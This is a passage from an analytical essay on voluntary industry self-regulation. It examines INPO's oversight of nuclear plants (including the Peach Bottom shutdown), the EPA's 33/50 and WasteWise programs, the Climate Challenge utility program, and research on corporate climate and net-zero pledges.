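INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the utility's two top executives. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and plant managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO moved the next evaluation up to December 1985. Its inspectors recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to a chronology by the watchdog group TMIA. Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a rating of 5.

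The oil spill commission wrote that an INPO grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for almost 15 months after receiving one. During 1986 Pate sent Everett a special letter about his managers' defensiveness, sent a team to check on progress, and met privately with the two top executives about an error with the control rods. The NRC fined the company $200,000 that June for a series of operator errors and found operations staff generally complacent. In October INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

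Neither INPO nor the NRC's routine oversight exposed the worst problems. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when that had no effect, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, after confirming that operators had been sleeping in the control room, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Pate's chronology gives no sign that INPO knew about the sleeping. Operators are unlikely to sleep in front of visiting inspectors, but the engineers were there shift after shift.

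INPO then set up a panel of five industry members, at Everett's request, to advise on the recovery. Pate warned a committee of the utility's board in August that the company's approach to running its plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. After another evaluation in September, INPO gave Peach Bottom a second 5. When its inspectors presented their findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

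In December INPO asked to see the company's interviews with its staff. The company refused at first, then gave way. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. They also said operators had laughed as they threw a quality inspector out of the room.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed corporate management. He also had someone ask the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. NEIL had been entitled to INPO's reports on the company since November 1984, as a condition of insurance, so it could have read about the problems long before. None of the 31 events in Pate's chronology is an action by the insurer.

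Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and resigned five days later. Everett retired in April, and TMIA attributes his departure to INPO's criticism. The co-owners sued, and the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators smaller amounts. The agency allowed a restart in April 1989. The company estimated that the shutdown had cost $300 million by then.

King and Lenox write that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. But Peach Bottom was shut down nine months before INPO's disclosure. Three years of private criticism from INPO had raised the plant's grade by one point, but it then fell back. Everett and Austin left only after INPO had taken its findings to the board, the owners and the NRC, which could keep the plant closed. This is hard to reconcile with Claims Journal's view that INPO doesn't depend on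 federal authority or public embarrassment.

Peach Bottom may be unrepresentative, though. Outsiders know about it because private pressure failed. If a chief executive fixed a plant after the November meeting, there would be no public letter about it.

### How much of the improvement came from INPO

By 2011 about 40% of sites had a grade of 1 and another 40 to 50% had a 2. Between 10 and 15% had a 3 or a 4, and INPO had given no 5 since the late 1980s. INPO now also monitors plants continuously, and in January 2026 just under 70% of the stations it oversees, including some abroad, were in the category for plants needing the least attention. It aims to raise that share to 90% by 2030, and to halve the number of events that could be precursors to serious accidents over the ten years from 2020. Gallier quotes an INPO executive as saying the industry has beaten the second target every year.

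These are INPO's measures of its own members, so an independent measure would be more convincing. Camacho describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Utilities had good reason to want both, since INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

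INPO's effect is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility joined. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care, however imperfectly, with other chemical companies, but INPO had no such comparison group. Suppose unexpected shutdowns fell from six per reactor per year to one. Researchers couldn't tell how many of those five INPO prevented without knowing how far shutdowns would have fallen anyway.

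They would surely have fallen somewhat. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and crews gained experience as their plants got past the troubles of their early years. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger incentive to keep reactors running. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own association, NEI, attributes 20 years of improvement to the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

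Comparing plants with low and high grades wouldn't settle the matter either, even if INPO published the grades, because a plant that gets a 4 in an unusually bad year will probably do better next time whether or not anyone puts pressure on its chief executive.

The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is fairly weak evidence that safety has improved. If the whole fleet averaged one such accident every 40 years, and that rate had not changed since 1979, the chance of having none in the following 47 years would still be about 31%.

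INPO has impressed people who have reason to criticize it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than anything his agency does. On this evidence, INPO probably made plants safer and more reliable, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

### Hostages of each other

The best-known explanation of why utilities accept peer inspection comes from Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which treats the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. The utilities were hostages because an accident at any plant could ruin the prospects of all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise describes INPO as based on the industry's recognition that one utility's actions affect all the others. This dependence was financial as well as reputational, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes reactor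 operators share the liability for a major accident.

Being hostages gives utilities a reason to care about one another's safety, but each is still tempted to free ride. As with tokens in the laboratory, a safety improvement can cost a utility more than it saves that utility, even if it saves the industry as a whole far more. Their shared interest gave the utilities good reason to create an inspectorate, and they needed one because that interest alone wouldn't have made each of them carry out the improvements.

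It is also doubtful that the utilities were conditional cooperators. In the basic token game, a player can respond to someone who gives too little only by giving less. A utility that let its own plant deteriorate because Peach Bottom was badly run would only have increased its own risks. Instead, INPO and executives from other utilities sent Philadelphia Electric more inspectors and advisers, and eventually exposed it. That looks more like punishment combined with help than matching. Because every utility faced the same inspections, there is also no way to know what any of them would have done if its peers had stopped trying.

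Several conditions that made this possible would be missing in an ordinary competitive industry. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they lost no customers by showing a neighboring utility how to run a plant better. They could also hope to pass their costs on to customers. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, Philadelphia Electric sought to recover $107 million through higher rates. A company with competitors might lose customers if it raised prices to recover such costs.

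The group was also small, and its members did similar work in places where experienced visitors could watch. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission thought INPO would be harder to copy in the oil industry partly because nuclear power has few sites and owners. Finally, a reactor can't run without a federal license. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, argues that effective programs need impartial checks and some way to punish members, often by drawing on the power of government.

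New reactor companies offer a rough test of how much the lack of competition mattered. An accident at someone else's plant would hurt them as much as it would hurt the utilities, perhaps more, since they have yet to sell much. But they compete with one another for investors and customers, and their designs are valuable secrets. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. One of the others, Oklo, said it hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit.

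Competition may not be the only reason the newcomers hesitate. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and many newcomers are years from generating electricity. Some are also willing to talk once their secrets are protected. Eleven reactor vendors were already in the supplier program, and INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more. But Gallier reports that INPO still has to persuade newcomers that sharing their experience is beneficial, even though they have as much to fear from one another's accidents as the utilities did in 1979.

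## The US 33/50 program on toxic releases

The EPA's 33/50 program is easier to study than INPO. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare with its members. Most companies eligible for 33/50 stayed out, and the Toxics Release Inventory recorded releases by both participants and nonparticipants. 33/50 was the EPA's first voluntary program and, unlike Responsible Care, had a numerical target for pollution.

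### A target without an enforceable pledge

In early 1991 the EPA chose 17 of the roughly 320 chemicals in the inventory, including benzene, toluene, lead and mercury. It aimed to cut national releases of these chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases here include waste that plants sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The targets were national, and each company could set its own goal or join without a numerical one.

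In its final record of the program, EPA (1999) counted 10,167 eligible companies. The agency never contacted 2,612 of them, so it invited about 7,555, although some studies give the larger figure as the number of invitations. 1,294 companies joined. The EPA approached the largest polluters first and pursued them hardest, and 64% of them joined, compared with less than 14% of the other companies it contacted. As a result, the participants made up an eighth of the eligible companies but accounted for more than 60% of 1988 releases.

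Members received certificates, a mention in the EPA's reports and some technical help. They could miss their targets or drop out without penalty. The EPA could compare pledges with 1988 releases for 779 companies, and found that 593 had met or beaten their targets and 186 had missed them. Combined releases from those 186 companies rose by 1% between 1990 and 1995. Some of them may have joined only symbolically, although growing output could also have raised their releases.

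### Cuts made before the launch

National releases of the 17 chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the country reached the 50% goal a year early. But 231 million pounds of that fall, or 31%, had happened by 1990, before the EPA sent any invitations. By then, the companies that later joined had cut their releases by 20.5%, compared with 7.1% for those that stayed out. A company that had gone from 100 tons in 1988 to 80 in 1990 could pledge to halve its 1988 releases and need to cut only 30 more tons.

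The largest single-year fall, about 20%, came in 1991, but the EPA didn't write to most companies until that July, so the program is unlikely to have caused all of it.

The law accounts for another part of the decline. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals from 1996. Releases of those two fell from 206 million pounds in 1988 to 26 million in 1995, a drop that made up more than a fifth of the total reduction. The ban does not explain why companies also concentrated on the other 15 targeted chemicals, whose releases fell by 40% between 1990 and 1995, compared with 25% for the rest of the inventory.

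Whether membership made the difference is less clear. Between 1990 and 1995 releases fell by 55% at members and 36% at other companies, but members had been ahead before the program existed. The average yearly declines, calculated from the EPA's totals, are more informative:

| | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year | +3.8 points |
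| Companies that stayed out | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year | +4.9 points |

Both groups sped up their cuts, and the outsiders did so slightly more. This suggests that joining achieved nothing, unless the program also helped outsiders. In a 1994 article in the magazine Resources, Arora and Cason had already noted the change in both groups and thought that new substitutes for the chemicals had made cuts easier for everyone. Pressure on all of industry, such as the prospect of new rules, would have produced the same pattern.

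### Inspections before and after joining

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether companies joined the 33/50 program to get regulatory relief. Their data covered 1989 to 1995 and included 319 manufacturers, with 1,257 plants, that the EPA had invited to join in 1991.

They estimated four equations. One predicts which companies joined, using their size, releases, earlier dealings with regulators and other characteristics. Another predicts each company's releases, weighted by toxicity. The other two predict how often regulators inspected a plant under the Clean Air Act and whether they took enforcement action against it, from a notice of violation to a criminal charge.

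Relief from regulatory scrutiny is worth most to companies that regulators already watch closely. If companies joined the program to get this relief, those with a history of inspections and violations should have joined more often, and regulators should then have scrutinized them less than similar companies outside the program.

Innes and Sam found that an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 made a company 12 percentage points more likely to join, a large difference given that about half of the sample joined. The estimate controls for company size, which matters because members had 34,000 employees on average and other companies had 5,000. It is significant only at the 10% level in their fullest model, and the number of earlier inspections predicts joining more reliably.

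They estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37%. The estimated reduction is 26% in a model based only on whether a plant had any inspection in a given year. The likelihood of enforcement action was 44% lower. The inspection figures exclude any further reduction that resulted from plants polluting less.

The EPA had told companies that the program was "enforcement neutral", meaning it would neither go easier on companies that joined nor give extra scrutiny to those that didn't. In 1994 Arora and Cason found some support for this in fines under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act. Eight of the 23 companies fined in 1993 were members, and those eight paid the most. But members tended to be large companies, which could expect large fines anyway, so the fines are weak evidence of how regulators would have treated them outside the program.

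The EPA's statement and the later findings may both be correct. State agencies carry out most enforcement, and even without instructions from the EPA, an overworked state inspector might skip a plant whose owner had just filed a plan to cut pollution.

The unadjusted figures also suggest that members' relief was mostly relative to non-members. Between the years before the program and the years after, the share of plants inspected at least once a year fell from 32% to 30% among members and rose from 25% to 28% among non-members. The share subject to enforcement each year rose in both groups, from 5.2% to 7.5% among members and from 6.1% to 10.6% among non-members. If inspectors merely shifted visits from members to non-members, comparing the two groups exaggerates what members gained. For example, if each group had ten inspections a year and inspectors shifted one from members to non-members,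 members would have 18% fewer inspections than non-members (nine versus eleven), although their own inspections had fallen by only 10%.

A well-run company might also have been more likely to join and less likely to worry inspectors. Innes and Sam controlled for earlier releases and violations, and they found no sign of such hidden differences in their tests. Their evidence for regulatory relief is good, though it can't show that any official meant to reward membership. A company that joined to get regulatory relief had no need to care what its rivals did.

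They found no sign that companies selling directly to consumers joined more often. That counts against the idea that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers. Arora and Cason had favored this explanation because industries that advertised heavily were more likely to take part.

### Why studies of the same program disagree

Innes and Sam also estimate that joining reduced members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with 70 to 85% of that effect coming in 1992. This estimate is probably too high, because their equation measures releases in pounds and members started with about 0.9 million toxicity-weighted pounds each, compared with 0.12 million for other companies. If the program had done nothing and every company had cut its releases by 40%, members would have cut 0.36 million pounds each and the others 0.05 million. An equation that allows for the same yearly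 change in pounds at every company could then attribute the 0.31 million gap to membership, which would look like a 35% cut. Members' releases did still fall by more in percentage terms, by an average of 50% between 1991 and 1995, compared with 34% at other companies, before any adjustment.

Other researchers are divided over the program's effect. In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Damon credited it with a reduction, which Innes and Sam put at less than 19%. In 2012 Bi and Madhu Khanna found a significant reduction among participating plants, and their estimates imply a cut of roughly 17 to 21%. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) and Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007 and 2012) found no effect.

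Studies of the program differ in whether they account for time. Nobody belonged to the program before 1991, so a study that ignores time can attribute to membership a drop in pollution that had other causes. Controls for each year remove changes common to all companies. According to Innes and Sam, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared when Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, accounted for time. But Innes and Sam also controlled for time, in a wider range of manufacturing industries, and still found an effect, so time controls can't fully explain why the results differ.

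Estimates of the program's effect may depend on whether they cover the two chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These made up only 14% of releases in 1988, but releases of them fell by 86% between 1990 and 1995. If members had used more of them than other companies did, an estimate that covered them would include part of the effect of the ban on these chemicals. Controls for each year wouldn't prevent this, because the ban would have affected members more than other companies.

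The apparent effect of joining the 33/50 program can disappear when the sample of companies changes, even before any statistical adjustment. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, the accepted version of their 2012 article, report that among all companies in the EPA's data, members cut releases by 41.8% between 1991 and 1995 and non-members by 30.4%. Among the 368 publicly owned companies in their main sample, members cut releases by 42.4% and non-members by 43.6%.

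They also define a participant differently. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant gained little by making its own commitment. Some still made one, and Vidovic and Khanna compared 126 such plants with 1,908 plants that made no commitment but belonged to companies in the program. They found no effect on releases.

This comparison could miss a real effect. A company with two identical plants might join, promise to halve its releases and do so at both plants, though only one of them wrote to the EPA. The difference between the plants would then be zero even if the program caused the entire cut. Vidovic and Khanna's result is therefore stronger evidence about plants' own commitments than about the program as a whole. Bi and Khanna's comparison group also included plants whose companies never joined, which may be why they found a reduction.

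That doesn't explain Gamper-Rabindran's result, since she counted every plant of a member company as a participant and still found no decline. But *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution, which is at least a plausible way for the program to have worked.

Comparing members with non-members will also understate the program's effect if non-members learned from members. Zhou and colleagues (2020) allowed for this and found a larger effect than earlier studies had. No method is clearly right, and the average effect could be anywhere from zero to a substantial cut in releases.

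### Large and small polluters

An average may hide opposite responses. Zhang and Neha Khanna (2024) argue in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* that what a company does after joining depends on how closely the public watches it. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* summarizes their results for 8,670 plants. Only the major polluters in the program cut emissions relative to non-participants, and some smaller polluters increased theirs.

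In their model, pollution hurts a company by attracting regulators and angering the public. Joining the program reduces both pressures, since inspectors turn to other companies and the public takes membership as a good sign. If nothing else changed, members would have less reason to limit their pollution. But a member also risks being called a greenwasher, a company that claims environmental virtues it lacks, and this risk rises steeply with the amount it releases. Above some level of releases, the added risk outweighs the reduced pressure, and joining gives the company more reason to cut its releases.

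Zhang and Khanna's 2020 draft estimates that level at about 89,000 pounds a year, the figure that best predicted which plants joined. Members above that level released 62% less than they would have outside the program, while those below it released 17% less. Among plants that joined in 1991, the estimated effect was a 55% cut for the large polluters and a 113% increase for the small ones.

The result for large polluters is more reliable than the one for small polluters. The estimated cut for large polluters stays between 55% and 69% across the draft's main analysis and robustness checks. For small polluters, the estimates range from a 34% cut to a 144% increase, depending on which plants are included and how the model predicts joining. It is fairly safe to conclude that small members cut pollution less than large ones, but not that joining made them pollute more.

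Small polluters could free ride without ruining the program. If a plant that releases 500,000 pounds cuts its releases by 55%, the 275,000-pound reduction would offset the increase from 27 small plants that each double their releases from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds.

The evidence that public scrutiny was the cause is weaker, because Zhang and Khanna infer scrutiny from the size of a plant's releases and don't measure press coverage, complaints or campaigns. Publicity could certainly influence large polluters. Soon after the first inventory came out, citizen groups paid for a full-page advertisement in the New York Times listing the ten worst corporate polluters of air, land and water. According to Arora and Cason, companies that featured prominently in the advertisement went straight to the EPA with pledges. The chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90% after discovering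 that it was one of the largest polluters.

But both episodes came before the 33/50 program, so there were no members to scrutinize. Zhang and Khanna's explanation requires that joining made the public watch a company more closely than a non-member that polluted as much. The EPA named members in its reports, but Innes and Sam found little evidence that the broader public noticed, and they observed that even a researcher needed some effort to get the list.

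Large polluters might have cut more for other reasons. The EPA gave the biggest companies most of its attention, both before and after they joined. A large plant can also spread the cost of new equipment over more pounds of pollution. A better test would compare equally dirty members in places with and without active environmental groups or newspapers. If scrutiny led to the cuts, members in places without these groups or newspapers should have cut less.

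In the 2020 draft, plants outside the program generally cut their releases more in industries where a larger share of plants had joined. Zhang and Khanna, following Zhou and colleagues, attribute this to the spread of cleaner technology. The same pattern would be expected if companies were cooperating conditionally, by matching their rivals' efforts, or if regulators were pressing some industries harder than others. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart using the data on releases.

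### Weaker demand for new rules

Even a program that cuts pollution could leave the public worse off if people conclude from it that stricter rules are unnecessary. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested experimentally how voluntary environmental programs affect support for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

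The experiments measured what people wanted governments to do, not whether any government dropped a rule. The 33/50 program was also unlikely to lead the government to drop one, since seven out of eight eligible companies did not join. The federal government still issued rules on hazardous air pollutants, including some of the 17 chemicals, during the 1990s.

Some participating companies may still have hoped to head off regulation. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join if their plants were in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that lobbies for stricter rules. That finding depends on their statistical adjustments, because average Sierra Club membership was slightly lower in the states where participating companies operated than in the states where other companies did.

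Less demand for regulation isn't always a loss. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) finds in a theoretical model that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. The harm from a delay depends on how much pollution the voluntary program leaves in place.

The finding about whole industries also makes conditional cooperation harder to identify. In the token game, each token is worth the same to the group whatever the other players give. Suppose instead that ten companies face a rule that would cost each $10 million, that joining a program costs $1 million, and that lawmakers will hold back only if all ten join. A company that expects the other nine to join saves a net $9 million by joining too, but if it expects even one to stay out, it would lose $1 million by joining. A company that cared only about profit would therefore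 join when its rivals did and stay out when they didn't, just as a conditional cooperator would.

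## Early and late joiners in voluntary climate programs

Another way to look for conditional cooperation is to compare companies that join a program early with those that join late. Late joiners can see how many of their rivals are already members. If companies match one another's effort, late joiners should do at least as much as the founders did. In a US climate program for electric utilities, late joiners seem to have done less.

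### The Climate Challenge program

In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering a cap on emissions with tradable credits. This was a regulatory threat to utilities, because generating electricity from fossil fuels produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. Their main trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the voluntary program Climate Challenge with the Department of Energy to show that mandatory cuts were unnecessary. The department said that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation, and that utilities might be able to count their reductions toward later requirements.

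Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. It faced no penalty for missing the commitment and could leave at any time. By 2000 utilities had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. They counted the 62 that signed at an official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners. These utilities had negotiated the rules with the department for more than a year before signing. Another 21 joined late, between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 did not join.

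To allow for self-selection, they worked in two stages. The first used each utility's size, political surroundings and other characteristics to predict how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out. The second related those probabilities to emissions:

$$r_{it} = \alpha\,\hat{p}^{\,\text{late}}_{it} + \eta\,\hat{p}^{\,\text{early}}_{it} + \gamma' X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $r_{it}$ is the carbon dioxide that utility $i$ emitted per megawatt-hour in year $t$, the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the predicted probabilities, and $X_{it}$ covers other influences, such as the share of electricity from fossil fuels and the age of the generating units. The coefficient $\eta$ is the difference between a utility certain to join early and a similar one certain to stay out. A separate model treated all participants as one group. The estimates for 1996 to 2000 were:

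| | Utilities | Difference from non-participants (tons per megawatt-hour) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 |

Only the estimate for early joiners is statistically significant. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cut their emissions, while late joiners mostly took part symbolically.

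The size of the early joiners' cut is hard to believe. In Delmas and Montes-Sancho's example, a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 would emit 0.204 in 2000 if it joined early. They describe this as a decrease of 14.1%, but it is a decrease of 70%, which a utility could hardly achieve in four years without replacing most of its power plants. The table's estimates are also hard to reconcile. The average of the early and late estimates, weighted by the number of utilities, is about −0.31, much further from zero than the −0.055 for all participants. The two models needn't agree exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the results depend on how the first stage predicts joining.

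Another problem with the comparison is that the second equation explains the level of a utility's emissions without including what the utility emitted before the program. It adjusts for the share of fossil fuels, but coal releases roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour as gas. A utility that had burned gas all along could therefore look like one that had cut its emissions after joining.

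The result for late joiners is weak for other reasons. The sample has only 21 utilities, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a reduction of 0.24 tons to an increase of 0.63 tons. Late joiners also had less time to change how they generated electricity. Utilities signed 18 agreements after the ceremony, and the ten signed in 1997 or 1998 left two or three years for those changes.

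### Pressure, earlier investment and cover

Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference to the pressure on each group. Belonging to the Edison Electric Institute roughly doubled the odds that a utility joined early instead of late, and being one of the four largest sellers in a state more than tripled them. The odds were also almost 50% higher where a state's members of Congress scored 20 points higher on a 100-point index of environmental votes. Utilities in such states had more to gain from heading off new rules. Large, well-connected utilities could also expect regulators, campaigners and their peers to notice whether they kept their commitments.

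This is plausible, but the same politics could have lowered emissions without the program. For instance, state officials under environmental pressure might have pushed a utility toward cleaner plants. Political pressure would then be a flawed instrument for joining. The second stage controls for two state policies, on renewable energy and disclosure, but this only partly addresses the problem.

Early joiners had also spent more on air pollution controls before they joined. They may have been cutting emissions anyway and signed early to put their reductions on record, in case the government later gave credit for them. The spending figures are only a rough guide to whether this was so, because they cover equipment such as scrubbers and precipitators, which remove sulfur and soot but not carbon dioxide. They are better evidence that early joiners were willing to spend on the environment in general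 than that they had already begun cutting greenhouse gases.

Late joiners had spent less on these controls than even the utilities that never joined, which suggests that some of them joined to avoid criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit called the Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had pledged to reduce, avoid or absorb more than 44 million metric tons of carbon equivalent. A utility that joined after that could reasonably expect the program to look successful without its help.

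### Following others into a program

Late joiners had the most peers already in the program and, by these estimates, contributed the least. They followed their peers in deciding to join, but there is no sign that they copied their peers' level of effort.

This isn't decisive evidence against reciprocity, because the early and late joiners were different utilities. A reluctant utility might contribute only once many others take part, and still contribute less than an enthusiastic founder. To identify reciprocity, researchers would need to observe the same utility when its peers make different levels of effort. Late joiners also knew who had signed and what they had promised, but could learn what members had done only from the members' own annual reports.

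The founders look more like conditional cooperators. They negotiated together for over a year and signed on the same day, so each knew that many others were making commitments. But they also faced the same regulatory threat, and they apparently kept contributing while the late joiners did little. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the founders tolerated this lack of effort because the departure of a prominent member might have caused the program to collapse. A conditional cooperator that noticed the late joiners' lack of effort would have reduced its own. The founders may have done so toward the end, but the estimate combines all five years and would hide a late decline.

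### Reporting in WasteWise

Delmas and Keller looked for the same pattern in WasteWise, which the EPA started in 1994 to reduce municipal solid waste. Joining was free. Members set their own goals and were supposed to report their results each year, but the EPA had never expelled anyone for failing to report, and members could advertise their participation whether or not they reported. About 150 members reported in 1999, which Delmas and Keller estimated was roughly 20% of all members.

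A questionnaire sent to all 947 members in December 1999 received 106 replies. Of those who replied, 64 said they were reporting, so the survey heavily over-represented members that reported. The answers were honest, though, since a check against the EPA's records found only one member that claimed to report and didn't.

Organizations that had joined to improve their relations with the EPA and learn about reducing waste were more likely to report. Support from the chief executive also made reporting more likely, while organizations that had joined because membership was free were less likely to report. Wanting a better reputation among employees and the local community made no clear difference, probably because the EPA knew who had reported and local people didn't. These results suggest that members did the work when it brought them the benefit they had joined for, which doesn't require them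 to care what other members were doing.

Delmas and Keller also conclude that later entrants were more likely to free ride, because they had learned that nobody enforced the rules. The evidence for this is weak. Members that joined between 1995 and 1998 didn't differ significantly from those that joined in 1994. Only the 1999 entrants reported significantly less, and some of them may not have had a full year of results to report when the questionnaire arrived that December. Members that didn't report may still have cut their waste.

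### Cleaner companies and carbon commitments

Later research covers far more companies. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) combined emissions data on 17,385 listed companies with records of climate pledges from 2011 to 2019, taken from CDP and the Science Based Targets initiative. CDP surveys companies about their emissions and targets, and 1,957 of the companies had declared a target to it. The Science Based Targets initiative checks whether targets are consistent with climate science, and 455 of the companies had made commitments to it.

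Companies with commitments emitted more on average than those without, but they were also larger. When Bolton and Kacperczyk compared companies in the same industry and adjusted for size and other characteristics, those with lower emissions were more likely to commit. In their fullest model, an increase of one standard deviation in direct emissions reduced the likelihood of a CDP commitment by 25% and of a Science Based Targets initiative commitment by 20%. These effects are smaller than they sound, because one standard deviation across the sample is roughly an 18-fold difference in emissions.

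Among companies that did commit, high emitters promised slower cuts. Companies also tended to measure their progress from a year when their emissions were unusually high. For example, a company that emitted 90, 110 and 95 units in three successive years could promise a 20% cut from the middle year. It would then have to reach 88 units, only 7% below its latest figure.

Bolton and Kacperczyk found that a company was more likely to commit if a larger share of its industry had already done so. As with the 33/50 program, this could reflect conditional cooperation or pressure on many companies at once, such as from a regulator or a group of investors. The finding concerns only the decision to sign.

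To see whether emissions changed, they paired each committed company with one of similar market value in the same industry that had made no commitment. Under both schemes, emissions fell more at the committed companies in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the third. Companies may have made the easy cuts first, or announced targets when they already expected their emissions to fall. Contributions in laboratory games also decline over time, but disappointment with other companies is an unlikely cause here because the number of committed companies was growing.

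In a separate analysis, companies that already had low emissions made larger proportional cuts after committing, which limited how much the pledges could reduce total emissions. The 2025 version of *Firm Commitments* keeps the main conclusions that companies reduce their emissions after committing, but that the effect on total emissions has been small and the companies that most need to cut have been the hardest to recruit.

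### The rush to net zero

Pledges have since become more ambitious and much more common. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, followed 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. The number with a target of net-zero emissions by around mid-century rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. By then most of the companies had a target, so if companies match their peers' effort, the later adopters had plenty of encouragement.

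Dietz and Hastreiter matched adopters with companies that had not yet adopted a target but were similar in size, emissions, climate management, region and industry. This left 906 companies, whose emissions they compared before and after adoption. Emissions tended to fall slightly more at the adopters, especially two to three years after the announcement, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Few of these companies had had a target in place for more than three years, and replacing a steel mill or a power plant takes longer than that.

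Companies that adopted targets did change somewhat in how they were run. They made more progress than companies without targets on demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios and using an internal carbon price, a notional charge for emissions that companies include when weighing up investments. Some of this progress came in the year before the announcement, mainly among companies that adopted targets in 2021. For those companies, announcing the target partly publicized a change that was already under way. On basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, companies without targets caught up.

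Dietz and Hastreiter's data don't clearly show the difference between early and late joiners found in Climate Challenge. In their broad emissions data, no year's adopters showed a significant reduction. They also had a more careful measure of emissions per unit of output for about 200 companies. On that measure, companies that adopted targets in 2021 and 2022 made significant reductions and earlier adopters didn't, although the sample was too small to match the companies. Earlier adopters did better only on the demanding management practices, where the 2020 group improved most. In the summary of their January 2026 draft, Dietz and Hastreiter wrote that the overall pattern was clearest among early adopters, but they dropped that claim from the April version.

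Companies could also have good reasons to follow one another without reciprocating. *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize* (Acharya, Engle and Wang, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that commitments by large companies and investors can coordinate spending on clean technology and make the transition cheaper. A company that waits for others and then buys the cheaper technology is responding to its price. In the paper's data, net-zero commitments are also associated with company size and with investors who have environmental goals and own shares in several companies.

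### Missed and revised targets

Halem and Kacperczyk found in *Behind Schedule* that 72% of companies with commitments were behind the path they had promised. A company can be behind schedule and still have cut emissions more than it would have without a target, so this figure is a better measure of broken promises than of free riding.

A company can also change its promise. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) covers targets from the public reports of 2,986 US companies for 2000 to 2024. About 1,000 had set a target to reduce emissions, and 676 had promised to reach net-zero emissions. Of the companies with targets, 83% had revised at least one before it fell due. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious, and the rest left its level unchanged. These figures ignore deadlines,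 so a smaller cut by an earlier date would count as less ambitious.

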